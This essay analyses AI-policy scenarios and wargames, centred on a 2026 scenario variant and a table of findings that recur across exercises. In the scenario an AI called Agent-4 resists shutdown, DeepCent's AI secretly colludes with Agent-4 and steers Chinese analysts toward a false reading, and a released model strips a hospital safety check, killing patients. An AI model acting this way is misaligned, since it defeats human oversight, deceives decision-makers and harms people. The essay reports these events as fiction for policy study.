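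AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant that gives OpenBrain two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind. It also assumes that Agent-4 resists shutdown and that the US government reacts somewhat more competently. The table shows how events at the companies change what the government does.

| What happens at a company | What the US government does |
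|---|---|
| NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die | The White House places more staff inside AI companies, and Congress makes them give the Energy Department their model weights for testing |
| A whistleblower leaks OpenBrain's internal memo about Agent-4 | The president orders that Agent-4 and Elaris's model test each other |
| The tests find that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned | The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down |
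| China's leading developer, DeepCent, advances rapidly after Chinese hackers steal Agent-4 | The president makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to Elaris |

The leak has the greatest effect. It forces the government to investigate and pushes NeuroMorph and Elaris to complete a merger they had been discussing, which gives the president another strong American company to rely on. In the earlier story, stopping OpenBrain would have meant stopping the only American developer near the frontier. Competition may weaken the signal that a voluntary halt sends to a rival, but it can also make a government more willing to order the leading company to stop.

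The order still does harm. In November of the story, the United States falls behind China for the first time, and the president makes OpenBrain sell its computers within weeks of the shutdown. A real company would probably sue, since it is doubtful that the Defense Production Act still allows a forced sale, but the story does not mention a lawsuit.

A new committee of officials and company leaders then takes over decisions at Elaris that affect national security. In a commentary on the scenario, its author calls this nationalization. It is closer to commandeering, because Elaris remains a company and the state never takes ownership.

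In the story, Beijing misreads the shutdown of Agent-4. Most Chinese experts are uncertain but lean toward the view that Washington stopped the model because it would not support American dominance. DeepCent's own AI, which is secretly working with Agent-4, steers them toward that conclusion. Chinese leaders find it easy to accept because they already believe that the United States wants to dominate the world, so a shutdown that should have reassured them confirms their suspicions.

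Later, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure in response. In the story, Washington treats the company's property as its own, even on foreign soil. That assumption is more plausible once officials are helping to run the company.

The author decided all of this, including how competent the government is. Kokotajlo commented that the story felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs. The author also chose to end with a treaty that holds, partly because a world war would have been harder to work out. One reader objected that the public would soon forget four hospital deaths. If so, the government would lose much of the political pressure behind its early moves.

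### Findings that recur

Some findings appear in several of these designs, while others depend on a single game or story.

| Finding | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Officials need companies' knowledge or models to judge an AI system | Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency, the 2026 variant |
| Fear of a rival's lead makes risky moves more attractive | Two Moonshots, Intelligence Rising, the 2026 variant |
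| The government supports or directs a company that it does not own | Two Moonshots, Intelligence Rising, the 2026 variant |
| The response to another country depends on a disputed explanation of events | Robot Insurgency, the 2026 variant |
| Players suggest giving a developer classified data | Two Moonshots only |
| Players ask for a back channel to Beijing before a crisis | Robot Insurgency only |
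| A race between two American companies provokes a Chinese attack | Intelligence Rising only |
| The president orders the leading company to shut down its best model | The 2026 variant only |

Officials' dependence on companies is the best supported of these findings. It appears in exercises with different kinds of crisis and in real events. In June 2026, for example, the US government learned of the weakness in Fable 5 from Amazon. The fear of falling behind is less convincing as a separate finding, because the designers started all three scenarios with a race between the United States and China.

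The games are weakest at showing how a rival state interprets a company's actions. RAND's players receive an intelligence briefing, and *Intelligence Rising* players often merge a company with its government before a rival could misread what the company did. A facilitator could test this by telling the Chinese team that Microsoft had continued a forbidden training run, while hiding whether Washington had approved it. Washington would have approved the run in half the games, and Microsoft would have acted alone in the rest. If the Chinese teams blamed Washington equally often in both versions, they would be failing to distinguish a company's defiance from its government's policy.
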